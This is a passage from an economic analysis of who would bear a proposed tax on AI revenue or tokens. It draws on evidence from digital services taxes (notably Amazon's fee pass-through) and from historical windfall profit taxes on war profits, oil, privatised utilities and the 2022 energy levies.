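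Developers also need their large margins on inference to pay for the next model. Zhang and colleagues calculate how quickly a leading model has to earn money to repay its development cost. A 3% revenue tax would reduce a 60% margin to 57%, so a model would need about 5% more revenue to repay the same cost. Developers that could not earn this might release models less often or leave the market. Customers would then bear part of the tax through slower improvement, even if prices never rose.

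### Subscriptions, free use and sales below cost

Many people pay a flat monthly fee for AI, so an extra question costs them nothing. A 3% revenue tax on a $20 subscription would be 60 cents for every subscriber. The developer could raise the price to $20.60, but it might prefer to keep the round price and lower the usage limit. Subscribers would still bear the tax, because they would get less use for the same money.

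With a fixed tax per token, the amount a developer owed for each subscriber would depend on how much that person used. At 50 cents per million tokens, it would owe $1 for someone who used 2 million tokens in a month and $30 for someone who used 60 million, which is more than a $20 monthly subscription would cover. The developer could raise the price for everyone, so that light users subsidised heavy ones, or set stricter limits and charge separately for use above them. Stricter limits seem more likely, because light users would have the most reason to cancel if the price rose.

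Free use brings in no revenue from users, so a tax on what customers pay would miss it. Under the broader reading of Casar's bill, the tax would also cover the market value of tokens used for free. If a free user's model processed 2 million tokens in a month at a market value of $5 per million, the 2% tax would be 20 cents. The developer would have no price to raise, so it would have to absorb the cost, show more advertisements or offer less free use. Lower limits would most affect people who can't afford a subscription. On OpenRouter, free versions of models accounted for a third of the traffic that Zhang and colleagues could match to known models in the first half of 2025, but only 9% between July and mid-October 2026.

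Some developers also sell below cost, or below the price they eventually want, to attract customers. Suppose each sale costs $20 to provide but brings in a customer who will generate $20 of profit later. The developer then sets its price as if the sale cost nothing, so a temporary revenue tax would leave that price unchanged, as in the example of a seller without running costs. Its investors would bear the tax. A permanent tax would also reduce the later profit, so the developer would have less reason to offer the discount.

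These discounts do end. Google roughly tripled the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek almost quadrupled the price of V4 Flash in August 2026. Zhang and colleagues interpret both increases as the end of promotional pricing after customers had adopted the models. A 3% tax would be hard to notice next to price changes of that size.

### What business customers would do with a higher bill

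Law firms that compete closely and all pay more for AI would tend to pass the increase on to their clients. A firm whose rivals use little AI couldn't raise its fees as easily, so its owners or staff would bear more of the cost.

The size of the increase depends on how many companies in the chain owe the tax. Under the estimated split of $100 of AI spending, the application firm keeps $40 and pays the developer $60. If only the developer owes a 3% revenue tax and everyone passes it on in full, the final price rises to $101.86. If the application firm owes it too, as it might under Casar's bill, the price rises to about $105, so a 3% tax raises the price by 5%. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt sales between businesses.

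For the average employer, the extra cost would be small. Firms told the Atlanta Fed (2026) that they spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. If all of the 2026 spending were taxable and prices rose by 3%, the tax would cost $62 per employee a year, or less than 0.1% of an employee's pay and benefits if those total $80,000. It could still matter to a software company whose largest expense after salaries is AI.

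Michel (2026) argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that workers would bear much of an AI tax because it would discourage investment in the tools that make them productive. Michel cites a review suggesting that a 1% increase in capital per worker raises wages by about 3%, which seems far too large. In a standard model, the same increase raises wages by about 0.3% if capital receives roughly 30% of income, which is about what Michel's own figures imply. It is reasonable to expect the tax to lower wages for workers who use AI as a tool, but the loss would probably be much smaller than the review suggests.

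### When the tax protects jobs and when it costs them

A higher price for AI encourages an employer to use people instead, but it also raises the employer's costs, which can lead to higher prices, fewer customers and less work for everyone. For competitive employers that use only AI and labour, a standard result in labour economics combines the two effects:

change in labour demand = s × (σ − η) × change in the price of AI.

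All changes are percentages, and wages stay the same. AI's share of the employer's costs is s, the ease of replacing AI with people is σ, and the elasticity of demand for the employer's product is η. The tax protects jobs if σ is larger than η and eliminates jobs if σ is smaller.

Suppose AI makes up 10% of a call centre's costs and its price rises by 3%. If people can easily take over the AI's work (σ = 2) and customers hardly respond to higher prices (η = 0.5), the call centre needs about 0.45% more labour. If a design studio faces the same increase, but its designers need AI to do their work (σ = 0.5) and its clients readily go elsewhere (η = 2), it needs about 0.45% less labour.

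Irwin and colleagues cite research in which early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI fared worse while experienced workers held steady. If AI replaces junior workers and assists senior ones, a token tax could help a law firm's new paralegals and slightly reduce demand for its experienced lawyers.

A 3% tax would save few jobs, though, because it changes an employer's decision only when the AI service and the worker cost nearly the same. If a support worker costs $60,000 a year, a 3% price rise saves the job only if the AI service costs between about $58,250 and $60,000 before the tax.

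Those decisions may not stay close for long. If the price of a given capability keeps falling by 71% a year, a 3% tax would delay the day when AI becomes cheaper than a person by about nine days, even if developers passed it on in full. A tax that raised prices by 50% would delay it by about four months. The delay would be longer if prices fell more slowly. A fixed tax per token would have a longer-lasting effect, because the price of a token could not fall below the tax unless developers sold at a loss.

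The table sets out who would probably bear the tax under different market conditions.

| Condition | Likely effect on prices | Who would probably bear most of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Many sellers, which can readily expand or cut supply | Rise by nearly the full tax | Customers |
| All chips in use, with no profitable alternative use | Little change | Owners of AI companies and their suppliers |
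| Large margins, and customers leave faster as prices rise | Small rise | Developers' shareholders |
| Large margins, and customers stay equally sensitive as prices rise | Rise by about the full tax | Customers, while shareholders also lose from lower sales |
| Fixed tax per token on cheap models | Could double or more | Users of cheap models |
| Flat subscriptions or free use | May stay the same, with lower limits | Heavy users and people who rely on free access |
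| Sales below cost to attract customers | Little change until discounts end | Investors first, then customers |
| Business customers that compete closely and all pay the tax | Rise for their own products | Final consumers |
| Business customers that cannot raise prices and use AI to assist staff | Little change for their own products | Their owners and workers |
| AI only slightly cheaper than labour | Rise for some services as people keep the work | Employers and their customers, while some workers gain |

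## Who has borne the digital services taxes?

A digital services tax (DST) is the closest thing to an AI revenue tax that governments have tried. It usually takes 2% or 3% of the revenue large technology companies earn from users in a country, with no deduction for costs. The most detailed study, of Amazon, found that sellers and shoppers bore most of the tax. There is much less evidence about online advertising, where economists have better reasons to expect the companies to bear the tax.

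### Taxing companies that have no local office

Under international rules dating from 1928, a country can usually tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explains that companies can now sell advertising or software to a whole country without a physical presence. Digital companies can also easily move profits to low-tax countries, because much of their value lies in software and other intangible assets. The European Commission estimated in 2018 that digital businesses paid an effective tax rate of 9.5%, compared with 23.2% for traditional firms.

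More than 140 countries have negotiated over a plan called Pillar One, which would let governments tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals where their customers are. Several European governments introduced digital services taxes as a stopgap during the talks. Pillar One has since stalled, and the taxes are still in place.

The table takes rates and thresholds from the Tax Foundation and revenue figures from CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, opposes these taxes, but most of its figures come from official sources.

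| Country | Rate | Main services covered | Worldwide revenue threshold | Domestic revenue threshold | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | Social media, search engines, marketplaces | £500 million | £25 million | $1,245 million |
| France | 3% | Marketplaces and other platforms, targeted advertising | €750 million | €25 million | $875 million |
| Italy | 3% | Advertising, platforms, user data | €750 million | None since 2025 | $720 million |
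| Spain | 3% | Advertising, platforms, user data | €750 million | €3 million | $463 million |
| Austria | 5% | Online advertising | €750 million | €25 million | $155 million |

These five taxes raised about $3.5 billion in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2021. But Hebous and colleagues calculate that DSTs bring in less than 0.1% of total tax revenue in most of the countries that have them.

Very few companies pay digital services taxes. The UK's National Audit Office found that 18 business groups paid the British tax in its first year, 2020–21, and five of them supplied about 90% of the money. Officials had trouble predicting who would owe the tax. Of 20 groups they initially expected to pay, 11 concluded they owed nothing.

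### American retaliation

Most of the companies that pay DSTs are American, and both the Biden and Trump administrations have objected to the taxes. In July 2020 the US Trade Representative ruled that France's DST unfairly targeted American companies and announced 25% tariffs on some French exports. The United States repeatedly delayed the tariffs, then dropped them in October 2021. That month, France and four other European countries agreed to withdraw their DSTs once Pillar One took effect. According to the Tax Foundation, that agreement has lapsed.

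Several governments have since dropped or cut their DSTs. India abolished one of its two levies in August 2024 and the other in April 2025. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026) lists Canada and Turkey as countries that gave in to American pressure. Turkey cut its rate from 7.5% to 5% for 2026 and will charge 2.5% from January 2027. Some recent US trade agreements also commit the other country not to impose a DST that discriminates against American companies.

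On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on US companies, overriding any existing trade deal. He may find this hard to carry out. The Supreme Court struck down his earlier country-by-country tariffs in February, and the global 10% tariff that replaced them could last only 150 days, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

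Despite the threat, Poland's digital ministry published a draft 3% tax five weeks later, which it expects to raise 31.7 billion zloty over a decade, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji chce nowego podatku* (2026). TaxProf Blog (2026) reports a similar bill in Belgium and discussion of an EU-wide tax whose revenue would go straight into the EU budget. António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' summits, warned in November that such a tax could anger Trump, according to Interia Biznes' *Bruksela szykuje nowy podatek*. A summit later that month ended without a budget agreement.

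Retaliation matters for incidence because it hurts people who have nothing to do with digital services. If the United States put a tariff on French wine, French winemakers would lose sales and American drinkers would pay more, no matter who bore the DST itself.

### What Amazon charged its sellers

Amazon sells its own goods and runs a marketplace where other firms sell theirs. Those firms pay Amazon a referral fee, typically 15% of the price, and many also pay Amazon to store, pack and deliver their goods. DSTs apply to what Amazon charges other sellers but not to Amazon's sales of its own goods.

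Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025), in *Navigating the Amazon*, used this difference to trace the tax first from Amazon to sellers and then from sellers to shoppers. For the first step, they collected 14 of Amazon's published price lists for storage and delivery, covering December 2017 to February 2022. France, Italy, Spain and the UK began collecting a DST during that period. Germany did not, so its fees help show what would have happened without the tax.

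On average, each percentage point of DST raised the fees by about 0.5%, so Amazon passed on roughly half of the tax. This average gives more weight to the fees that apply to more products. When Langenmayr and Muddasani weighted every fee category equally, Amazon appeared to pass on nearly all of the tax.

The results also varied widely by country. The table shows the change in fees and, from the study's second step, the change in shop prices.

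| Country | DST rate | Rise in Amazon's fees | Rise in other sellers' prices, relative to Amazon's own | Extra paid by shoppers per €1 or £1 of tax (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| France | 3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6%, not clearly different from zero | 0.8% | 0.2 to 1.1 |

Most of the 6.8% rise in Britain probably had causes other than the tax, because Amazon's price lists described a 2% charge to cover it. In Italy, Amazon may have absorbed much of the tax to attract sellers, because its market share there was relatively low. In Spain, fees rose only after six months, when Amazon published its next price list.

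In a revised version of the study, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) conclude that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full amount of the tax, which suggests that the earlier estimate of half was too low.

### What shoppers paid

For the second step, Langenmayr and Muddasani compared what outside sellers and Amazon itself charged for identical products on the same website. The outside sellers used Amazon's delivery service, and the DST applied to the fees for that service but not to Amazon's own sales. The comparison covered the year before and the year after each country began collecting the tax.

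In France, a typical item cost about €18 before value-added tax. The DST on Amazon's fees for that item comes to about 23 cents, but outside sellers' prices rose by 25 to 53 cents more than Amazon's own. Shoppers therefore paid 1.1 to 2.3 times as much in higher prices as the government collected in tax.

This is surprising because a seller that raised its price by 40 cents to cover a 23-cent increase in costs would normally lose customers to rivals. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that sellers may have rounded up to prices ending in 49 or 99 cents, or that Amazon raised other fees that the study did not cover. Sellers that add a fixed percentage to their costs would also raise prices by more than the tax. But ratios above 1 could also mean that the comparison picked up something other than the DST.

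Comparing outside sellers' prices with Amazon's own could understate what shoppers lost, because Amazon can raise its prices when outside sellers raise theirs. Langenmayr and Muddasani checked for this by comparing Amazon's prices for the same product across countries, and found almost no change linked to the tax. The comparison could also overstate the loss. Britain and Italy began collecting their taxes in early 2020, just as the pandemic disrupted deliveries, and France and Spain began within weeks of Britain's departure from the EU single market. If either event raised small sellers' costs by more than Amazon's, the study would wrongly attribute the resulting price difference to the DST.

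Book prices offer a partial check on whether the tax caused the price increases. France, Spain and Italy have laws that let publishers fix the price of new books, usually for a limited period, while Britain abolished its system in 1995. If the tax was the cause, outside sellers should have raised book prices less than other prices in France, Spain and Italy, but not in Britain.

As expected, British book prices rose about as much as other prices, and Spanish book prices barely changed. In France, however, outside sellers' book prices fell by nearly 4% relative to Amazon's, although fixed prices should have stayed the same. In Italy, book prices moved like other prices despite the law. The test supports the claim that sellers passed on the tax, but it also suggests that other factors were affecting prices at the time.

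A later court ruling complicates the French result. In *SAS Amazon Online France* (2025), an administrative court in Cergy-Pontoise decided that Amazon's delivery service for sellers was separate from its marketplace and fell outside the French DST. It ordered the government to refund €23.9 million for 2019. If the ruling stands and applies to later years, French sellers paid higher delivery fees to cover a tax that Amazon did not owe on those fees. Amazon would then have gained from the increase, unless it returned the money to them.

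Even with these problems, Amazon is unlikely to have borne most of the tax in France, Spain or Britain. Amazon said that its British and French fees included a charge for the DST. The exact ratios are much less certain.

### Surcharges, a forecast and trade figures

Google also adds a DST surcharge to advertisers' bills, which Hebous and colleagues list as 5% in Austria, 3% in Spain, 2.5% in Italy and 2% in both France and Britain. The French and Italian surcharges are lower than those countries' 3% taxes, so Google appears to absorb part of the tax there. Amazon now charges similar fees in Italy and Spain as well as France and Britain, so any discount it gave Italian sellers may have been temporary. Apple also passed on the British tax, according to the Tax Foundation.

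A surcharge on a bill does not show who bears the tax, particularly in advertising. Google sells much of its advertising by auction. If an advertiser is willing to pay £1.02 for a click and learns that Google will add 2%, it can lower its bid to £1. If every advertiser does this, they pay the same total as before and Google loses 2 pence per click. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) points out that companies may also set prices for political effect. They could raise prices conspicuously to turn voters against a DST, or hold them down to win goodwill.

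In 2019 Taj, a French tax firm in the Deloitte network, forecast that consumers would bear about 55% of the French tax, businesses that use the platforms about 40%, and the large internet companies only about 5%. CCIA, the technology trade association, paid for the study, and opponents of DSTs often quote it. The forecast that the platforms would bear little of the tax fits the later Amazon results reasonably well, but it is not separate evidence of what happened.

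If a DST makes foreign digital services more expensive, a country should buy fewer of them. Hebous and colleagues looked for this effect in trade figures for 2005 to 2023. They compared each adopting country's imports of digital services with its imports of other services, before and after the tax, and then compared the change with the corresponding change in countries without a DST. This removes the effect of anything that changed all of a country's service imports, such as a recession.

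Imports of digital services fell by a statistically significant amount relative to other services. Hebous and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that customers bear at least part of the tax, but acknowledge that it does not cleanly identify who pays. Their "digital" category is also a poor match for what digital services taxes cover. It consists of telecommunications, computer and information services, while trade statistics normally count advertising under other business services. Measured imports could also fall if a company started billing its customers through a local subsidiary, with no change in what anyone paid.

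### Why a platform might not pass on the tax

A platform often serves two groups that value each other's presence. Shoppers come to Amazon because it has many sellers, and sellers come because it has many shoppers. A tax on what one group pays can therefore change what the platform charges the other.

Suppose a company sells a device for €10 less than it costs to make, because each buyer later brings in €10 of advertising revenue. A 3% tax on that revenue leaves the company with €9.70 per buyer, so it might raise the device's price by 30 cents. Device buyers would then bear a tax that legally applies only to advertising. *Taxing One Side Hurts the Other*, by Kind, Schindler and Schjelderup, studies a platform that sells hardware to consumers and advertising to firms. It shows that a digital services tax can leave consumers worse off and even reduce the tax revenue of the country that imposes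 it, as the platform shifts towards the untaxed side of its business.

Other models by Kind and various co-authors suggest that a tax on sellers' fees could instead lead Amazon to lower them. Amazon could rely more on income from shoppers, for instance by selling more subscriptions to Prime, its membership scheme, and might cut its fees to attract more sellers and make Prime more appealing. Langenmayr and Muddasani found no sign of this. Amazon changed its Prime prices only once in the years they examined, in August 2022, and did so in Germany at the same time as in the four countries with a DST.

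A simpler reason to expect platforms to bear the tax is that serving one more user may cost them almost nothing, as with traditional software. In EconoFact's example, Facebook earns $3 billion from British advertisers, and a 2% tax takes $60 million of that without changing the price that earns Facebook the most profit.

Many countries charge mining and oil companies a royalty because the profit comes from a deposit that the company can't take elsewhere. Cui and Hashimzade (2019) defend DSTs on similar grounds in *The Digital Services Tax as a Tax on Location-Specific Rent*. They argue that a platform earns economic rent from the users in a particular country. Facebook can move its patents to Ireland but not its French users, so a tax on revenue from those users would take part of the rent without driving the platform away.

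This defence works best when revenue is nearly all rent. It is weak for Amazon's delivery business, which needs more warehouses, vans and staff as it delivers more parcels, and so has a reason to pass on the tax. The strongest evidence that customers bear DSTs therefore comes from a business where economists would expect them to. A similar study of search or social media advertising would test the rent argument more fairly. Langenmayr and Muddasani cite related research on Facebook, which found that higher corporate taxes raised advertising prices. This is some evidence against the idea that advertising platforms absorb the taxes they owe, although it concerns a different tax.

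### How a 3% tax can take 39% of income

DSTs can also cascade. *Taxing the Matchmakers*, a Tax Foundation paper (Cole 2026), gives the example of a small French guesthouse that pays an online travel agency €200 for finding it a guest. The agency spends €25 of this on search advertising and pays €20 to a firm that shows ads to people who looked at the guesthouse but did not book. That firm pays a social media company €15 for the ad space.

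| Company | Revenue | Income before DST | 3% DST | DST as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | €200 | €10.00 | €6.00 | 60% |
| Search engine | €25 | €5.00 | €0.75 | 15% |
| Advertising firm | €20 | €1.00 | €0.60 | 60% |
| Social media company | €15 | €3.75 | €0.45 | 12% |
| Total | €260 | €19.75 | €7.80 | 39% |

The guesthouse spends €200, but the four companies together report €260 of revenue because €60 passes between them. Cole argues that this penalises specialisation, since a single company that did all four jobs would owe €6.

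But most of the 39% comes from the low profit margins that Cole made up for the illustration, not from cascading. That single company would still lose 30% of its income, because the four companies together keep less than €20 of the guesthouse's €200. Double counting adds only the remaining €1.80 of tax. If the travel agency kept €60 of its €200 instead of €10, the tax would take about 11% of the companies' combined income.

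Cole also assumes that all four companies are large enough to owe the tax. This is possible, since search and social media companies are very large and at least one advertising specialist, Criteo, exceeds France's thresholds. In many real chains, though, some of the firms would be too small.

The example also holds prices fixed, so the companies bear the entire tax. If each company raised its price enough to protect its income, the guesthouse would pay about €208, an increase of 4%. With only one company, it would pay about €206. Cole recognises that companies would probably pass on some of the tax, and that this would ease the burden on those with thin margins. The 39% loss of income and the 4% price rise are alternative outcomes, so critics of DSTs should not add them together.

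### What carries over to AI

AI services resemble Amazon's delivery business more than Facebook's advertising because every additional answer costs money to provide. This gives developers a reason to pass on a revenue tax, and they could do so quickly. In the Amazon study, fees rose as soon as the company issued a new price list. AI developers could also add the tax as a separate line on business customers' bills, as Google does.

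The estimate that Amazon raised its fees by between half and all of the tax fits AI best, because it measures how much of the tax a large technology company passed on to its direct customers. The ratios above 1 describe what small shops then charged for physical goods, so they are a poor guide to the price of a chatbot subscription. They do suggest that a software firm that builds on someone else's model might raise its own prices by more than the tax.

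A company that sells AI directly to its users has no second group of customers, so the more complicated platform models mostly don't apply. They become relevant if a chatbot carries advertising. A tax on advertising revenue could then lead the developer to limit free use or push people towards paid subscriptions, much as the device maker in the earlier example reduced its discount.

When France taxes Google, any part of the tax that Google absorbs falls mainly on foreign shareholders, so France gains revenue partly at other countries' expense. If the United States taxed its own AI companies, many of the shareholders who lost would be Americans, and foreign governments would have little reason to retaliate. A European tax on American AI services would probably draw the same threats of retaliation as a DST, and European exporters could bear part of its cost.

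## What have windfall profit taxes raised and discouraged?

A windfall profit tax, unlike a digital services tax, is supposed to take only profit that investors did not expect, such as an oil company's gains when a war raises oil prices. In theory, it can raise money without changing prices or investment. But governments have seldom designed one to take only unexpected profit. Several of their "windfall" taxes applied to sales or prices instead of profits, and others lasted much longer than planned.

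### Why an unexpected profit is easy to tax

Suppose a company made an unexpected $1 billion last year and the government takes half of it. Nothing the company does now will change that bill, so it has no reason to change its prices or output, and its shareholders bear the tax.

A tax on current profits can work similarly if it lets companies deduct all their costs, including a normal return for investors. *Excess Profit Taxes*, an IMF working paper (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon 2022), compares this with an ordinary corporate tax, which doesn't let companies deduct the return shareholders need. If shareholders need 8% and the corporate tax rate is 25%, a project has to earn 8% / (1 − 0.25), or about 10.7%, to be worth doing. If the company can deduct the 8%, a project that earns 8% is still worthwhile.

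Investors also have to believe that the government won't impose another one-off tax. Slides from the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Is it time for a windfall tax?* (2022) point out that a "one-off" tax can make companies worry about others, even if the same one never returns.

Suppose investors can fund a $100 million project that has an equal chance of returning $60 million or $160 million. The average return is $110 million, so the project looks worthwhile. If they expect the government to take half of any gain, the good outcome falls to $130 million and the average to $95 million, so they don't invest. If the government also covered half of any loss, the bad outcome would improve to $80 million and the average to $105 million, and the project could go ahead. This is why another IMF paper, *Taxing Windfall Profits in the Energy Sector* (Baunsgaard and Vernon, 2022), recommends letting companies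 deduct past losses from later profits.

### Taxes on war profits

Early in the First World War, 22 countries introduced some kind of excess profits tax. Most defined normal profit as either a company's average pre-war profit or a fixed return on its capital, often between 5% and 8%. By 1918 Britain taxed the excess at 80%. A firm whose profit rose from £100,000 before the war to £250,000 would have owed £120,000 and kept £130,000.

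These taxes raised a lot of money. According to Hebous and colleagues, Britain's tax supplied 32% of government revenue in 1918, or 4.5% of GDP. An American version, with rates of up to 95%, supplied about 22% of federal receipts in 1943.

It is harder to say who bore these taxes. British companies earned an average return on equity of about 26% before tax and 15% after tax in 1915–18, compared with about 10% after tax in the years before the war. Shareholders therefore did better than in peacetime, even after the tax. But companies may have earned some of the 26% by raising prices because of the tax, and the government was itself a major customer.

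### An American oil tax that ignored profits

From 1971 the US government limited the price of domestic oil. When President Carter decided in 1979 to phase out the limits, Congress expected producers to make enormous gains from wells they had drilled when prices were much lower. Congress enacted the crude oil windfall profit tax in April 1980 to take part of those gains.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* explains that, despite its name, this was an excise tax on each barrel:

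tax per barrel = tax rate × (selling price − base price).

For most oil from older wells, the rate was 70% for large companies and the base price averaged $12.81 in 1980. At that year's average world price of $32.37, a company owed about $13.69 a barrel. Pumping costs affected the tax only through a cap of 90% of the net income from each barrel. Congress set lower rates for newly discovered oil because it thought higher prices would encourage drilling but have little effect on old wells.

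Oil prices fell, although forecasters had expected them to keep rising and some thought they would exceed $50 a barrel by 1985. Meanwhile, inflation adjustments raised the base price. By 1988 the average oil price was $13.25 and the base price for older wells was $19.54, so producers owed nothing.

| Fiscal year | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue | Actual as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
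| 1981 | $21.0 billion | $16.9 billion | 81% |
| 1982 | $32.3 billion | $22.0 billion | 68% |
| 1984 | $37.1 billion | $8.1 billion | 22% |
| 1986 | $40.9 billion | $8.9 billion | 22% |
| 1987 | $52.5 billion | $15 million | Less than 0.1% |
| 1980–1990 | $392.9 billion | $80.1 billion | 20% |

The government's net gain was only about $38 billion, mainly because companies deducted the windfall tax from their taxable income. Congress repealed the tax in August 1988. By then it was raising almost nothing, but about a million producers, including landowners with a share in a well, still had to follow its complicated rules.

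Producers bore nearly all of the tax while it lasted, because refiners could buy imported oil, which was exempt, and had no reason to pay American producers more than the world price. The tax could still reduce output. If a barrel cost $20 to pump and the producer kept only $18.68 after tax, the producer had good reason to leave it in the ground, although the cap on the tax would have weakened that incentive.

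The Congressional Research Service estimated that the windfall profit tax reduced domestic oil output by 320 million to 1,269 million barrels between 1980 and 1986, or 1.2% to 4.8% of production, depending on which of three supply elasticities it assumed. Imports replaced the lost oil, which made the country more dependent on foreign suppliers.

Rao (2018), in *Taxes and US Oil Production*, measured the elasticity instead of assuming it, using monthly records from California's onshore wells. Neighbouring wells often faced different tax rates, so Rao could compare how their output changed and separate the effect of the tax from that of world prices and technology. A 10% fall in the after-tax price reduced a well's output by about 3% to 4%. At an elasticity of 0.3, the Congressional Research Service's method gives a loss of roughly 480 million barrels, or 1.8% of production.

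Most of that response came from operators who pumped more slowly, and few closed their wells. They slowed down partly because the tax was due to expire, and they could sell the same oil later without paying it. Rao therefore considers the estimate an upper limit on how much a permanent tax would reduce output from existing wells. But the estimate excludes exploration, so the total loss of oil could have been larger.

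Some members of Congress want to use a similar formula. According to Georgia Tech, a 2026 bill from Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and Representative Ro Khanna would take half of the oil price above its 2025 average of $69. At July's average of $84, that would be $7.50 a barrel. A company that spent $80 to produce a barrel would lose $3.50 instead of making $4. Representative Brad Sherman's bill would take everything above $75, or $9 a barrel. Taxing imports too would remove refiners' reason to switch to foreign oil, but the Congressional Research Service warns that it would raise oil prices, so consumers would bear more of the tax.

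### Britain's tax on old profits

The British tax of 1997 came much closer to the theory. Conservative governments had sold state-owned telephone, gas, water and electricity companies on the stock market in the 1980s and 1990s. The Labour Party argued that the prices had been too low, and it introduced a one-off tax on the companies in its first budget after winning that year's election.

The *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* (1997) compared each company's sale price with what its later profits suggested it had been worth:

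tax = 23% × (9 × average annual profit − value at sale).

The average normally covered the company's first four full financial years after the sale, and it was multiplied by nine to estimate the company's value. For example, if the government sold a company for £1 billion and its profits then averaged £180 million a year, its estimated value would be £1.62 billion. The windfall would be £620 million, and the tax about £143 million.

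An extra £1 million of profit in each of those four years raised the tax by £2.07 million, about 52% of the extra £4 million. If managers had known about the tax in advance, they would have had much less reason to cut costs. But most of the companies had closed their accounts for those years long before 1997, so they could no longer change those profits.

For the same reason, the revenue was easy to predict. The government aimed to raise £5.2 billion, and Bond, Klemm and Simpson (2001), in *Labour and Business Taxes*, report that it raised about that much from more than 30 companies. The two successors to British Gas had a combined bill of £704 million, according to The Independent's *Budget '97* (1997).

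The tax probably had little effect on household bills. It did not make gas or water more expensive to supply, and regulators capped many of the companies' prices. In Hansard's *Windfall tax*, a member of Parliament asked how the tax would affect bills, and a Treasury minister replied that price caps were a matter for the regulators. A regulator could still have allowed higher prices later if investors had demanded higher returns for the risk of another such tax.

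The shareholders who bore the tax were often not the ones who had made the gains. Someone who bought electricity shares at the sale and sold them a year later kept the whole profit. A pension fund that bought those shares just before investors learned of the tax lost money, though it had received none of the windfall. The formula also taxed companies the same way whether the government had undervalued them or their managers had improved them.

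Economists disagree about the tax's wider effects. Economics Observatory's *Levies on energy profits* describes the evaluations as mostly negative and cites studies that found harm to investors' confidence, later job losses and no abnormal returns to tax. Chennells (1997), one of the economists it cites, is less negative in *The windfall tax*, concluding that a one-off tax on past profits should be efficient if companies believe it will not be repeated.

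That belief would have been hard to hold for long. In 2001 Bond and colleagues credited the government with resisting the temptation to tax banks or North Sea oil producers in the same way. A year later the government introduced a 10% supplementary charge on North Sea profits. This was a continuing tax on future profits, so it did not break the promise about utilities, but it was the kind of change investors had reason to fear.

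### The jobs programme it paid for

The money went to the New Deal, a set of programmes to help unemployed people find work. The best-known part, the New Deal for Young People, began as a pilot in January 1998 and went nationwide in April. People aged 18 to 24 who had claimed unemployment benefit for six months had to take part. They received intensive help finding a job, and some employers received a subsidy for hiring them.

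In *Evaluating the Employment Impact of a Mandatory Job Search Program*, Blundell, Costa Dias and colleagues (2004) compared places that started the programme early with places that started later, and people young enough to qualify with people slightly too old. They found that the programme raised the share of participants who moved into work by about 5 percentage points. An earlier version of the study puts this at a 20% improvement, which means roughly 30 in every 100 found work instead of 25. They also looked for signs that participants had taken jobs from other people, a common problem with such schemes, and cautioned that the effect might be smaller in the longer run.

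This is encouraging for anyone who wants to spend tax revenue on unemployed people, but it is little evidence for or against the tax. Bond and colleagues argue that the tax and the programme should be judged separately, because the government could have paid for the New Deal from other taxes and spent the windfall money on defence. The programme also helped young people during an economic expansion, so it is weaker evidence about experienced workers whose occupation is disappearing.

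### The energy levies of 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 drove up oil and gas prices, and European governments taxed the resulting profits to help households with their bills. Britain's Energy Profits Levy, announced that May, added 25 percentage points to the tax on profits from producing oil and gas in Britain and was due to end by December 2025. The government expected it to raise £5 billion in the first year, and the Centre for Progressive Policy's *Funding fair growth* reports that it raised that amount.

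Like American producers in the 1980s, North Sea companies sell at prices they can't control, so their owners probably bore most of the levy. The government worried that the companies would invest less, so it let them deduct £180 from their levy profits for every £100 they invested, which saved them £45. Deductions from existing taxes already saved them about £46, so taxpayers in effect covered about £91 of the £100.

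Such generous relief can make a bad project profitable. Suppose a company spent £100 on a project that would return £80 after the levy ended, when the tax rate would be back to 40%. The company would pay about £9 of the cost and keep £48 of the return, although the project lost £20 before tax. Without the levy, it would have paid about £54 for the same £48 and would not have invested. Hebous and colleagues say this risk arises whenever a temporary tax gives relief at a high rate and later profits are taxed at a lower one. They add that such relief favours companies with profits to deduct from over new companies that have none.

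The levy then lasted longer than companies had planned for. Conservative governments raised the rate to 35%, extended the levy to 2028 and announced that it would run for another year (Full Fact, *The Conservatives*, 2026). Labour later raised the rate to 38%, removed the main investment allowance and moved the end date to 2030. Harbour Energy, then the largest North Sea producer, blamed the levy when it cut jobs in 2023. But companies have an interest in blaming taxes, and North Sea production had already been falling for two decades, so it is hard to tell how much investment the levy prevented.

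The European Union's "solidarity contribution" instead required member states to take at least 33% of fossil-fuel companies' profits above 120% of their 2018–21 average, in 2022, 2023 or both. A refiner that had averaged €1 billion and then made €3 billion owed at least 33% of €1.8 billion, or €594 million. The average included 2020, when the pandemic caused oil demand to collapse, so some of the "excess" profit was a recovery. Baunsgaard and Vernon advise governments to tax profits above a set return on capital instead of using an arbitrary comparison period.

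The European Commission expected the contribution to raise about €25 billion. *A Modern Excess Profit Tax* (2022), a note from the EU Tax Observatory, proposed taxing the rise in energy companies' stock-market value instead, also at 33%, and estimated that this would raise €65 billion. Companies would find this tax harder to avoid because they can't move their market value to a low-tax country. But a share price reflects expected future profits, so a company could owe tax on profits it never makes.

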